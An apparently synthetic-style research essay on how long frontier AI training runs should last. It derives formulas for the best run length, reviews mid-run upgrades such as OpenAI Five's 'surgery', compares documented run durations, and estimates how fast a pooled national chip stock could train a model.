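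Epoch AI argues that uncertainty about the future makes the best run shorter, because it discourages investors from tying up money in long projects. A developer who hasn't started can still respond to a new method or a cheaper chip. Uncertainty also raises the average gain from waiting. If algorithms are equally likely to improve twofold or sixfold next year, the average gain is fourfold, more than the 3.5-fold gain at the midpoint of the two growth rates. This reasoning suits a developer who wants the best result on average, but one who must reach a certain level by a certain date might prefer to start early, in case the improvements don't come.

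Epoch AI also expects technical failures to shorten the best run. When Meta trained its OPT models, it couldn't keep a cluster of 128 servers running for more than a day or two without a breakdown. But such breakdowns don't change the best length by themselves. If they waste a tenth of every week, they waste the same share of a short run as of a long one, so the best length is still 1/g.

A risk of losing the whole run is different, because it grows with the length. An undetected bug might force the developer to throw away months of training, for example. If the chance of this is constant over time, with a continuous yearly rate r, the length with the highest expected effective compute is:

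best L = 1 ÷ (g + r)

With a 20% chance of losing the run in any year, r is 0.22, and the best length falls from 8.6 months to 7.4.

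## Adjusting the best length for capped chips and mid-run upgrades

The 1/g rule assumes that a developer can always put more chips to use, and that a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. A developer with an enormous number of chips may be unable to use them all in one run, which favors longer runs. Developers can also change much of their chips and algorithms during a run, which weakens the case for waiting to start.

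### When extra chips are no use

If a developer has so many chips that the parallelism ceiling, rather than money, limits the size of the run, a bigger budget next year is no reason to wait, because the run couldn't use the extra chips. Waiting for faster arithmetic also helps little if latency is the limit, because the fixed overheads take just as long on a chip with twice the peak speed. The main reason to start later is then better algorithms.

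Doubling the length of a run doubles its compute if the number of chips is fixed, but can roughly quadruple it at the ceiling, where adding chips stops helping. The extra time allows a larger model, which can use more chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph supply the relation between time and the largest feasible run, and Epoch AI supplies the method for choosing a starting date. Neither combines the two, so the results here are new arithmetic and not a published estimate. If the largest feasible run grows as L^p, a run that ends at the deadline has effective compute proportional to:

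L^p × e^(−g × L)

This is highest when p ÷ L equals g, so:

best L = p ÷ g

When p is 1, this is the old rule, and when p is 2, the best run is twice as long. With p at 2, if algorithms improve 3× a year and nothing else does, g is ln 3 and the best length is 22 months. If algorithms improve 6× a year instead, the best length is 13 months.

| Algorithmic progress per year | All chips in use (p = 1) | Spare chips (p = 2) | Spare chips (p = 3.3) |
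|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10.9 months | 21.8 months | 36 months |
| 4× | 8.7 months | 17.3 months | 29 months |
| 6× | 6.7 months | 13.4 months | 22 months |

The last column uses DeepSeek's optimistic law for batch sizes.

A run of the wrong length now loses a larger share of the possible effective compute than before. With p = 2, a run of half the best length gets 68% of the best possible effective compute, compared with 82% under the old rule. A run of twice the best length gets 54%, compared with 74%.

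People on AI forums make a similar argument that developers train today's models quickly, but very long runs would make more sense near the limits of what is technically feasible. The formula supports this, but it also implies that even at those limits, a run of four or five years would be far too long unless algorithmic progress slowed down a lot.

The ceiling can rise, though, which is another reason to wait. If latency fell by 10% a year, the largest feasible run would grow by 23% a year, and the best length at 3× a year would drop from 22 months to 18. Better connections between chips matter more for a developer who wants to stay within the efficient limit. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, that limit rose from 3 × 10^27 FLOP for the V100, a 2017 chip, to 2 × 10^28 FLOP for the H100, a 2022 chip. Growth at that rate would shorten the best length to 16 months.

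Batches have grown even faster, about 30-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro in 2026. Some of that growth came from training on more text, which allows larger batches with the same methods, and a developer gets that part by running longer rather than by waiting. If better methods explained all of the growth, the ceiling would be rising about 3× a year and the best length would be only 11 months.

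### When the spare chips run out

A longer run at the ceiling needs more chips as well as more time, so the best length is p/g only while the developer has spare chips. Once all the chips are in use, compute grows only in proportion to time, and the best length returns to 1/g.

The best length therefore depends on how long a run must be to use the whole pool. If that length is between 1/g and p/g, it is the best length, because a shorter run would leave useful chips idle and a longer one would gain too little to make up for its older algorithms. If that length is below 1/g, the best length is 1/g. If it is above p/g, the best length is p/g, and some chips stay idle.

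With batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, a 12-month run can use about 10 million H100s efficiently, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the run. At 3× a year, three pools would give three different answers:

| Pool of H100s | Run length that uses the whole pool | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 months | 10.9 months |
| 15 million | 18 months | 18 months |
| 30 million | 36 months | 21.8 months |

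In the last case, the run would use about 18 million chips and leave 12 million for other work.

Current batch sizes raise these thresholds considerably. With DeepSeek-V4 Pro's batch size, even a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to one in 32 of its experts could keep about 160 million H100s busy in a 10.9-month run. A longer run would be justified only with more chips than that.

A shortage of data could also rule out the longer run. The factor of four assumes that the developer doubles both the model's size and the amount of training text whenever the time doubles. At the efficient limit for 4-million-token batches, a 22-month run would train a model with about 95 trillion parameters on 1,900 trillion tokens, which is 190 passes over a pool of 10 trillion. If the developer has to keep the model and batch sizes fixed, extra time allows only proportionally more compute, so p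 is 1 even if spare chips are available.

### Adding new chips during a run

A developer can save the weights and the optimizer's state partway through a run, stop, and resume on a larger cluster. OpenAI did this repeatedly in 2018 and 2019, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The run used between 480 and 1,536 GPUs to calculate gradients, and the team adjusted the batch size several times as the number of machines changed.

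Epoch AI worked out what this does to the best length. Suppose the total money available grows at a rate g_I, and the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at g_H. The developer spends everything it has at the start, then spends new money on chips as soon as it arrives. Compute by the deadline has two parts:

compute = chips bought at the start × L + chips bought later × the time each has left

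Starting a little later affects both parts. The first grows at the rate g_H + g_I, because the developer begins with better chips and more money, but it loses some running time. The second part shrinks, because money that would have arrived during the run now arrives before it. Setting the total change to zero gives:

(g_H + g_I) × L − 1 − g_I × L = 0

The budget terms cancel, which leaves:

best L = 1 ÷ g_H

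To see why they cancel, consider money that will arrive in March. A developer will spend it on chips in March whether its run started in January or starts in March. Either way, the money buys the same chips, and they run until the same deadline, so it gives no reason to prefer one starting date. Better hardware is still a reason to start later, because money spent in January can't buy the chips available in March. At the 2022 rate of hardware progress, the best length is 3.6 years, the same as if budgets didn't grow.

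This changes if a run has to keep the algorithm it started with. Chips bought in March then use January's algorithm if the run started in January, but March's if the developer waited until March to start. The new money is once again a reason to wait, although a weaker one than if the developer couldn't add chips mid-run.

In May 2026, Epoch AI added an equation for this case, which it credits to Sebastian DeLorenzo. With g_A for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and G for g_H + g_I, the best length satisfies:

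(1 + g_A ÷ G) × g_H × L + (g_A × g_I ÷ G²) × (e^(G × L) − 1) = 1

The exponential term reflects the growing stock of chips that would have to run the old algorithm. The equation has no simple solution for L in general, but a computer can solve it numerically. Without algorithmic progress, L is 1/g_H, and without budget growth, it is 1/(g_H + g_A).

With the growth rates from 2022, the answer is 10.2 months. The same equation gives a shorter run at the 2025 rates, with algorithms improving 3× a year and hardware 1.35×. Both columns assume that budgets, where they grow, do so by 2.8× a year:

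| Case | 2022 rates | 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets grow, but the run keeps its original chips | 6.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Budgets grow, and new chips join the run | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |
| Budgets don't grow | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |

The equation also shows that budgets can be left out completely, as in Epoch AI's 2025 update, only if developers can add chips during a run and the new chips can use new algorithms. If the new chips can't, the best length differs by two months. That matters little so close to the optimum, but it is a reason to look more closely at whether algorithms can change during a run.

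### Ten months of changes to one model

Berner and colleagues describe the best-documented attempt to keep improving a model instead of starting over, the training run for OpenAI Five. This system played the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, mostly by having it play against itself. The run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, but only 180 of those days were spent training. Restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the rest.

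Over those ten months, the team made more than twenty major changes to the model and the game, about one every two weeks. Some followed new versions of Dota 2. Others gave the model more information about the game, let it control more actions or made it larger. One change in August 2018 enlarged it from 44 million to 157 million parameters. The team called these changes "surgery". It also attempted many others that failed.

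In each operation, the engineers tried to leave the model exactly as skilled as before. To add units to an ordinary layer, they gave the new units random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero. The new units had no effect at first, and training then changed the zeros wherever the units were useful. This didn't work for the main part of the network, which feeds its output back into itself. Zeros would have left the new units identical to one another, and large random weights would have disrupted play. The engineers instead used small random weights, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill.

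The engineers introduced changes to the game gradually, raising the share of practice games that included them from zero to 100%. They had learned to do this from an action called buyback, which a script had controlled at first. When they handed control to the model, it used buyback badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. After each operation, the engineers also set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust before the weights started changing.

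After the run, OpenAI trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the code and the game. Rerun took two months and 150 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This was about 20% of the compute OpenAI Five had used by the time it beat the champions. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it. OpenAI Five had leveled off at a lower skill level.

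OpenAI couldn't have trained Rerun at the outset, because the final recipe came out of ten months of work on the first model. Berner and colleagues also calculate that restarting after every change would have taken 40 months (twenty restarts of two months each), though they add that in practice they would have made fewer changes. The team moved to one new version of the game eight days before the championship match, which left no time for a two-month restart. Surgery also gave the engineers a skilled model on which to test features that matter only in expert play.

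The first model spent much of its training on older versions of the game and on failed experiments, so the fivefold difference in compute doesn't measure algorithmic progress. The comparison also doesn't show why the first model leveled off. The many changes may have damaged its ability to learn, or one early choice may have held it back.

Rerun is probably the closer comparison for developers of language models, because they can test most new methods on small models and start the large run with a recipe that works. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the task is well understood from the start.

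### Continuing an old language model or starting afresh

More recent experiments test the choice directly on language models. The simplest way to reuse an old model is continued pretraining, which trains the same model on more text. The alternative is to enlarge it first, by adding layers or making them wider.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tried both in over 450 runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They varied D1, the number of tokens in the original training, and D2, the number in the second stage. The loss fitted this law, in which A, a, b, c and E are positive constants:

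loss = A × D1^(−a) × D2^(−b + c × log D1) + E

Training the old model for longer (a larger D1) gives the second stage a better starting point, but it also makes the exponent on D2 smaller, so each further token improves the model less.

Liew and Kato then compared a 500-million-parameter model, enlarged to 1 billion by stacking a second copy of its layers on top, with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The enlarged model had the lower loss after a small number of new tokens, but its advantage shrank as the number grew, and the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. Liew and Kato counted only the second-stage tokens, not the compute used to train the original 500-million-parameter model. That makes sense for a developer who already has such a model, but including that compute would favor training from scratch even more.

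The effect seems hard to avoid, since it also appeared when Liew and Kato continued training from a copy saved before the final drop in the learning rate. They found larger gradients in heavily trained models during the second stage, which suggests that these models have reached parameter values that make further learning difficult. The law also predicts that, with enough new text, a lightly trained starting model will outperform a heavily trained one. They tested this with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to confirm or refute it.

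Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, studied how much a developer can usefully enlarge a model. They trained language models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. Their method multiplies the old weights by 0.4, sets the new weights to zero and adds random noise to all of them. The enlarged model predicts poorly at first but soon recovers, and it reaches a lower loss than a model enlarged by the older method, which is designed to preserve the original model's behavior. OpenAI required surgery to leave the model's skill intact. That may therefore have been unnecessary for the larger network, although OpenAI also needed a working player at all times.

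The benefit shrank as the enlarged model grew relative to the original, and beyond a certain ratio, training from scratch worked just as well. Doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable gains. Gains were largest with at most 20 tokens per parameter and shrank with more text. Mallik and colleagues add that developers rarely enlarge old models in production, despite years of research on doing so.

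These limits are tight for a developer at the frontier. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which at 20 tokens per parameter doubles the size of the model. A model from last year's largest run would already be at the edge of the useful range, and a model from two years ago would be well outside it. Developers also often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which favors a new start. (All these experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than the largest current ones, so the exact limits may differ.)

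Continuing works much better when the second stage is short. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares two models with the same architecture and 1.1 billion parameters. One continued from TinyLlama, a mostly English model that had already trained on a trillion tokens, and scored 27.1 on a set of Portuguese tasks. The other started from scratch and scored 11.7, even though it trained on 120 billion Portuguese tokens, twice as many as the continued model. The continued model had far more training in total, so this isn't a test of equal compute, but it does show how much a developer with a limited budget can gain from someone else's earlier run.

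### Planning to enlarge the model

Some researchers plan from the start to enlarge a model during training, which avoids starting from an overtrained one. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) describes runs that begin with one layer, or none, between the model's input and output and add the rest later. Early steps use less compute because the model is still small. Both dense and mixture-of-experts models trained this way reached the same loss with less compute than training at full size throughout, and the advantage grew with the size of the run. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also finds that enlarging a model during training can make its loss fall faster as compute increases.

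The 2025 experiments used 50 and 100 tokens per parameter and enlarged the models by much more than a factor of two, so their results seem to contradict those of Mallik and colleagues. The results probably differ because Mallik and colleagues widened a fully trained model, while the 2025 experiments added layers to a model still in training. A one-layer model is also unlikely to have settled into a solution that the larger model must unlearn.

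Planned growth could also help a developer at the latency limit, since the shortest possible step is proportional to the number of layers. If a one-layer model could take the first half of the steps in a 100-layer run, the minimum run length would fall by almost half. But the growth has to be planned from the start of the run, so a developer who learns of the method after training a full-size model for six months would have to start again to benefit from it.

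### What carries over and what doesn't

Some improvements fit into an existing run easily. Faster software, for example, changes how quickly the chips work and leaves the model alone. Others depend on how far the run has got:

| Improvement | Can a developer use it in a run already under way? |
|---|---|
| More or newer chips | Yes, after dividing up the work again |
| Faster software | Yes, fully |
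| Better learning rates or batch sizes | Yes, for the remaining steps |
| Better training text | Yes, for the remaining text, but with less effect late in the run |
| Better reinforcement learning | Yes, after pretraining |
| A larger model | Up to about twice the size, and best when the model has had little training |
| A smaller model, or one with parts removed | Usually needs a new start |
| A different architecture | Needs a new start |

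Removing parts of a model mid-run is difficult. Surgery on OpenAI Five had to preserve the model's behavior, which generally ruled out deleting weights, so the final model still had inputs for information it no longer received. Changing the architecture is even harder, because an LSTM's weights have no counterpart in a Transformer. Berner and colleagues, Liew and Kato, and Mallik and colleagues all used Adam or AdamW throughout, so their results don't show whether a run could switch to a new optimizer such as Muon halfway.

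The 1/g calculation extends to a mixture of the two kinds. Let c be the growth rate of the improvements that carry over, and r the growth rate of everything that needs a new start, including better hardware for money the developer has already spent. Then:

best L = ln(1 + c ÷ r) ÷ c

If almost nothing carries over, this is close to 1/r, the old rule. With algorithms improving 3× a year, hardware 1.35× a year and a fixed budget, the best length depends on the share of algorithmic progress that carries over:

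| Share that carries over | Best length |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 months |
| A quarter | 9.6 months |
| Half | 10.9 months |
| Three quarters | 13.0 months |
| All | 16.8 months |

Even in the last row, the developer has a reason to wait, because its money would buy better chips later. This doesn't apply to a developer that already owns all the chips it plans to use. If that developer could also adopt every new algorithm mid-run, it should start at once.

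The nanochat example from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the share. With cheaper hardware excluded, software tuning accounts for 20% of the saving on a logarithmic scale and better data for 45%. The best length is 9.3 months if only software carries over, and 12 months if data carries over fully as well. When budgets also grow by 2.8× a year and the developer spends the money as it arrives, the same method gives 7.2 to 9.5 months. So upgrades during a run change the original 8.6 months by a few months at most.

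An improvement that doesn't carry over leaves the developer with a choice between finishing the run and abandoning it. If the new method makes the same chips k times as efficient, restarting is worthwhile when:

k > total run length ÷ time remaining

Restarting a run halfway through is worthwhile only if the new method is more than twice as efficient as the old one. With a fifth of the time left, it must be more than five times as efficient. Steady progress won't reach these thresholds in a run of the right length. At 3× a year, algorithms become only 1.5 times as efficient by the midpoint of an 8.6-month run. Gradual improvement never justifies a restart if the run is no longer than one divided by the rate of algorithmic progress. A developer who chose the length well should therefore abandon the run only for an unusually large breakthrough, preferably an early one.

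## How long real training runs have lasted

The largest training runs with known durations have lasted about three months. The formulas in the last two sections mostly gave best lengths of six months to a year. Either the formulas leave out some reasons to stop early or developers don't plan their runs this way, and there is evidence for both.

### Documented durations

Epoch AI keeps a table of training times for notable AI models, the newest from July 2025. It includes these language models:

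| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 38 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 117 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
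| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

Only six runs in Epoch AI's table used more than 10^25 FLOP, and all six took between 89 and 104 days.

The longer runs used much less hardware. LG's EXAONE 4.0 and Falcon-180B each trained at about the speed of 600 H100s at 40% utilization, calculated by dividing compute by training time. xAI's Grok 3 used 130 times as much compute as EXAONE 4.0 in two thirds of the time. A developer with few chips has to train longer to get a large model, so these long runs are little evidence of what a developer with many chips would choose.

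The figures are approximate. Epoch AI gives 89 days for Llama 3.1 405B here but 72 days elsewhere, and Meta's compute and speed figures imply 67. Developers also don't all measure the same period. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, accepts a duration given to one significant figure, whether it covers training alone or also the evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that follow.

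The longest reinforcement learning entry is OpenAI Five, at 296 days, including 180 days of training. DeepMind's game-playing systems took much less time, 20 days for AlphaGo Zero and 44 for AlphaStar.

Developers rarely say how long they train a language model with reinforcement learning. This mattered little when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning and other later stages now use a considerably larger share, so pretraining time covers less of the training.

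One of the few detailed records from 2025 comes from the Korean model Solar Open, which was trained on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes logs from August to December 2025. Over 73 days, the Solar Open team started 224 training sessions that used more than one server, or about three a day, so a run that looks continuous in a table of durations can include hundreds of restarts.

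### Are runs still getting longer?

The longest trend, in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024), starts in 2010. Since then, training times for notable models of all kinds, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model, have grown by 1.2× a year.

Training runs have lengthened faster at the frontier. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out, and found that run length grew 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. If this continues, frontier runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. The interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, mostly because the limit is uncertain.

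The six largest runs don't fit this trend well. If training time had grown 1.4× a year from GPT-4's 95 days, it would have reached about 180 days by the time Grok 3 came out, but Grok 3 took 90. Nearly all the increase among the best-known models came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when training time rose from 15 days to 95. Six runs are too few to prove that runs stopped getting longer in 2023, especially since most developers don't publish durations, but they suggest that the May 2027 date is too early.

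No published evidence from 2026 shows the largest runs getting longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, still attributes the growth in compute since 2020 to longer training, more chips, and better chips, but it gives no new figure for run length. None of the analyses listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from September to early December gives one either.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, which includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models trained on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, which would take 116 days to do the same amount. Neither figure suggests that these runs were much longer than the ones in the table, but Anthropic hasn't said how long its largest runs took.

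Nesov also thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining some models after releasing a version. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, might be Fable 5.0 with more pretraining. If so, it's no longer clear when a run ends. A developer could train the same weights for a year and release a model every few months, which would avoid most of the disadvantage of a late release. A table based on release announcements might not show this as one long run.

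### A test of the 1/g rule

In spring 2023, students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, with mentors from Epoch AI, checked the 1/g rule against past runs. They started with 746 runs from Epoch AI's databases but could use only 95, mainly because most entries didn't record a duration.

The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or 180 days (about 5.9 months). It was almost certainly OpenAI Five, since the run dated from 2019 and the length matches exactly. With the growth rates the students used, the rule gave upper limits of 42.6, 10.0, 9.1 and 5.4 months, depending on which trends it included. Only the 5.4-month limit, which assumes that hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow, was shorter than the longest run.

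The 5.4-month limit applies to runs that keep their original chips and algorithms. OpenAI changed both while training OpenAI Five, so it is a poor counterexample even to that limit. Falcon-180B, which came out after the test, is a better one because it was an ordinary language model and also took 180 days.

The students then asked whether developers choose run lengths the way the rule assumes. A developer who wants the most computation per dollar should use recent chips, but the average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years old, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. The average age was 3 years in runs of over 10^20 FLOP, even though developers of larger runs should have had more reason to care about efficiency.

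If developers traded run length against better chips, as the rule assumes, the longer runs from any one year should have less computing speed per dollar. The students found this pattern only in 2016, for which they had four runs. Most runs are shorter than the one to two years between chip releases, so starting a few weeks later usually wouldn't have given the developer a better chip.

They also found that longer runs got far more computation per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have gained by training for longer. This evidence is weaker because the students charged each run the full purchase price of its chips, however briefly it used them, so a two-day run was bound to look wasteful next to a two-month one. They acknowledge that the correlation isn't surprising.

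Finally, they asked researchers directly, but many didn't reply or couldn't discuss it. Members of the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it. These members also claimed that GPT-4's training took longer because OpenAI changed hardware partway through, but this is secondhand.

The students concluded with over 95% confidence that the rule doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and with 85% confidence that it won't in the future. They still considered most of its upper limits plausible. Based on the longest runs so far, they roughly estimated that runs would last at most about six months until 2030.

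The first conclusion is convincing for ordinary runs but less so for the largest ones, which Epoch AI's rule is about. The test counted 10^20 FLOP as large, but GPT-3 took 3,000 times as much compute, so the large runs must have included many modest ones. The upper limits held up, but as the students point out, this is also weak support for the rule, because many other theories would predict runs of under nine months too.

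### Why developers stop early

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI later replied to the students that the argument still gives a good upper limit, and that he expects a limit of about a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. But he agreed that developers consider other things when they choose how long to train. As he understands it, they mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it later.

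Sevilla gives no formula for this, but the 1/g calculation can be adapted. Suppose a developer wants its model to compare as well as possible with its rivals' models on the day of release, and keeps the same chips throughout the run. Then g is the rate at which the rivals' effective compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5× a year. If algorithms also improve 3× a year, g is ln 15, or 2.71, and the best length is 4.4 months. If they improve 6× a year, it is 3.5 months. These rough estimates are much closer than 8.6 months to the three months of real runs.

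*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier calculation, a run of half the best length produced a model 1.7 months behind the best possible one. By Amodei's standard, that is a large loss, and so is a month of extra training that improves the model only slightly.

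Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, not to wait for better chips or algorithms.

Technical failures are a less obvious reason to keep runs short, though they are common. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that in a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs, faulty GPUs alone have a 91% chance of causing a breakdown within three hours.

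Recovery can also be slow. Nvidia's communication software waits ten minutes by default before timing out on an unresponsive chip, and reconnecting 2,048 GPUs can take another 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). If both delays had followed each of Meta's failures, the run would have lost about 14% of its time. Each failure also erases any work done since the model was last saved.

But the number of failures depends on chip-hours. A run on twice the chips for half the time has about as many failures, and each one stops twice as many chips. Ordinary breakdowns are therefore a reason to use fewer chips for longer, though faster recovery weakens this effect. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports tests on a 2.3-billion-parameter model in which training resumed about half a minute after a failure. A normal restart took 150 seconds and then had to repeat the lost work. One of the simulated failures came 2,366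 steps after the last save, so a normal restart would have had to repeat 82 minutes of training.

Under the 1/(g + r) formula above, only the risk of losing a whole run favors a shorter one. Small tests don't catch every problem. Solar Open's team ran into a storage bottleneck at around 60 servers that no test on two to four servers could have predicted. Developers still put a lot of effort into testing. Epoch AI, citing media reports, says most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training released models or serving users. A long final run would take chips away from those experiments.

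### Compute growth without longer runs

Epoch AI breaks the yearly growth in leading models' training compute since 2018 into three parts:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale. Together, the three multiply to 3.6× a year. (A direct estimate gives 4.2×, because some models lack figures for one part or another.)

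If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would drop to 1.69 × 1.41, or 2.4× a year. After three years, a frontier run would have 28% of the compute that the old trend predicts. To stay on the trend, developers would have to multiply the number of chips by 2.6 each year instead of 1.69.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds a smaller drop in growth for frontier language models since 2020. Their training compute grew 4.8× a year. To remove the effect of longer runs, the paper calculates how much compute the hardware used for each of the 19 models with enough data would have supplied in exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2× a year, with an interval of 2.3× to 4.3×.

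Developers may already have made up for the lack of longer runs. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, training compute grew 17-fold in a little under two years, or about 4.3× a year, while run length stayed almost the same. The growth came from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these were among the largest of their time.

The hardware for another such step exists. *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, a 90-day run there would do 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 times Grok 3's total. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Building a new gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years.

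A developer can't scale up training indefinitely by buying a growing share of the world's chips. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been growing 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. If run lengths stay fixed and training compute keeps growing 4.8× a year, the largest run's share of that total has to double every year. If the largest run today used 1% of the total, the largest run in a little over six years would need all of it.

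## How fast a pooled chip stock could become a trained model

Suppose one actor, most likely a government, takes control of most of the world's AI chips and wants to train the most capable model it can with them. How long this takes depends on whether one run can use all the chips, and on the work needed before and after the run.

### The size of the pool

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* database compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which usually gives the same ratios as 16-bit speed. Most of its figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

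A pool of 15 million H100-equivalents would be three quarters of the chips sold. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so only the US government could gather a pool of this size within its own borders.

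The stock has grown since then. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6× over a year. At that rate, the 20 million would become about 52 million by the end of 2026, with perhaps 40 million running.

### Can one run use the whole pool?

At 40% utilization, 15 million H100-equivalents deliver 6 × 10^21 FLOP per second, or 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, the efficient limit for a three-month run is only 2 × 10^28 FLOP, so many of the chips would go to waste. But the pool's compute grows in proportion to time, and the limit grows with the square of time. The two are equal when:

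4.7 × 10^28 × (months ÷ 3) = 2 × 10^28 × (months ÷ 3)²

This gives 7.1 months and a run of 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP.

The seven-month estimate is sensitive to the assumed utilization. The earlier table of pools gave 18 months for 15 million H100s because it assumed they ran at full rated speed, which supplies more compute than a seven-month run can use. The estimate also gets longer if whatever holds the chips to 40% utilization makes every step 2.5 times as long. The amount of compute a run of a given length can use then falls to about a sixth, and using the whole pool takes at least 44 months.

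Batch size matters far more. Quadrupling the batch to 16 million tokens, which Meta used in 2024, raises the limit sixteenfold, to 3.2 × 10^29 FLOP in three months. That is nearly seven times what the pool can do. Even a sixth of it, 5.1 × 10^28 FLOP, would be slightly more than the pool can do. The same calculation works for larger pools:

| Pool (H100-equivalents) | Compute in three months (FLOP) | Shortest run that uses the whole pool, 4-million-token batches | The same, 16-million-token batches |
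|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 4.7 × 10^28 | 7.1 months | 2 weeks |
| 40 million | 1.3 × 10^29 | 19 months | 5 weeks |
| 100 million | 3.2 × 10^29 | 47 months | 3 months |

The last row is the world chip stock that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected for the end of 2027. The limits in the last column would also roughly apply to a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to one in 32 of its experts and trains with DeepSeek-V4 Pro's batch size of 94.4 million tokens.

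So the answer depends on the assumed batch size, and the 4-million-token assumption is out of date. Communication within a cluster would not prevent an actor with current methods from using the whole pool in a three-month run.

Getting enough text is harder. At 20 tokens per parameter, 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP would train a model with 20 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens. With only 10 trillion good tokens, the run would have to pass over them 40 times, which is more than most experiments with repeated data support. The actor might do better to train several smaller models side by side, or to use part of the pool to generate text.

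The run would still use about 135 times as much compute as Grok 3, the largest run in Epoch AI's table of known durations, and over 2,000 times as much as GPT-4. If training compute grew 4.8× a year from Grok 3's release in February 2025, the largest run would reach this size in the spring of 2028. An actor that had started with the pool at the beginning of 2026 would have been about two years ahead of that trend.

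Matching Grok 3's training compute would take about a week. The whole pool could supply that much in 16 hours, but with 16-million-token batches, only about 1.4 million of the chips could efficiently train a model that small.

### Before and after the run

The limits above apply to one well-connected cluster, but a pooled stock would be scattered. Even Colossus 2 has only a tenth of the 15-million pool's capacity. In June 2025, the largest site in Epoch AI's records was in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

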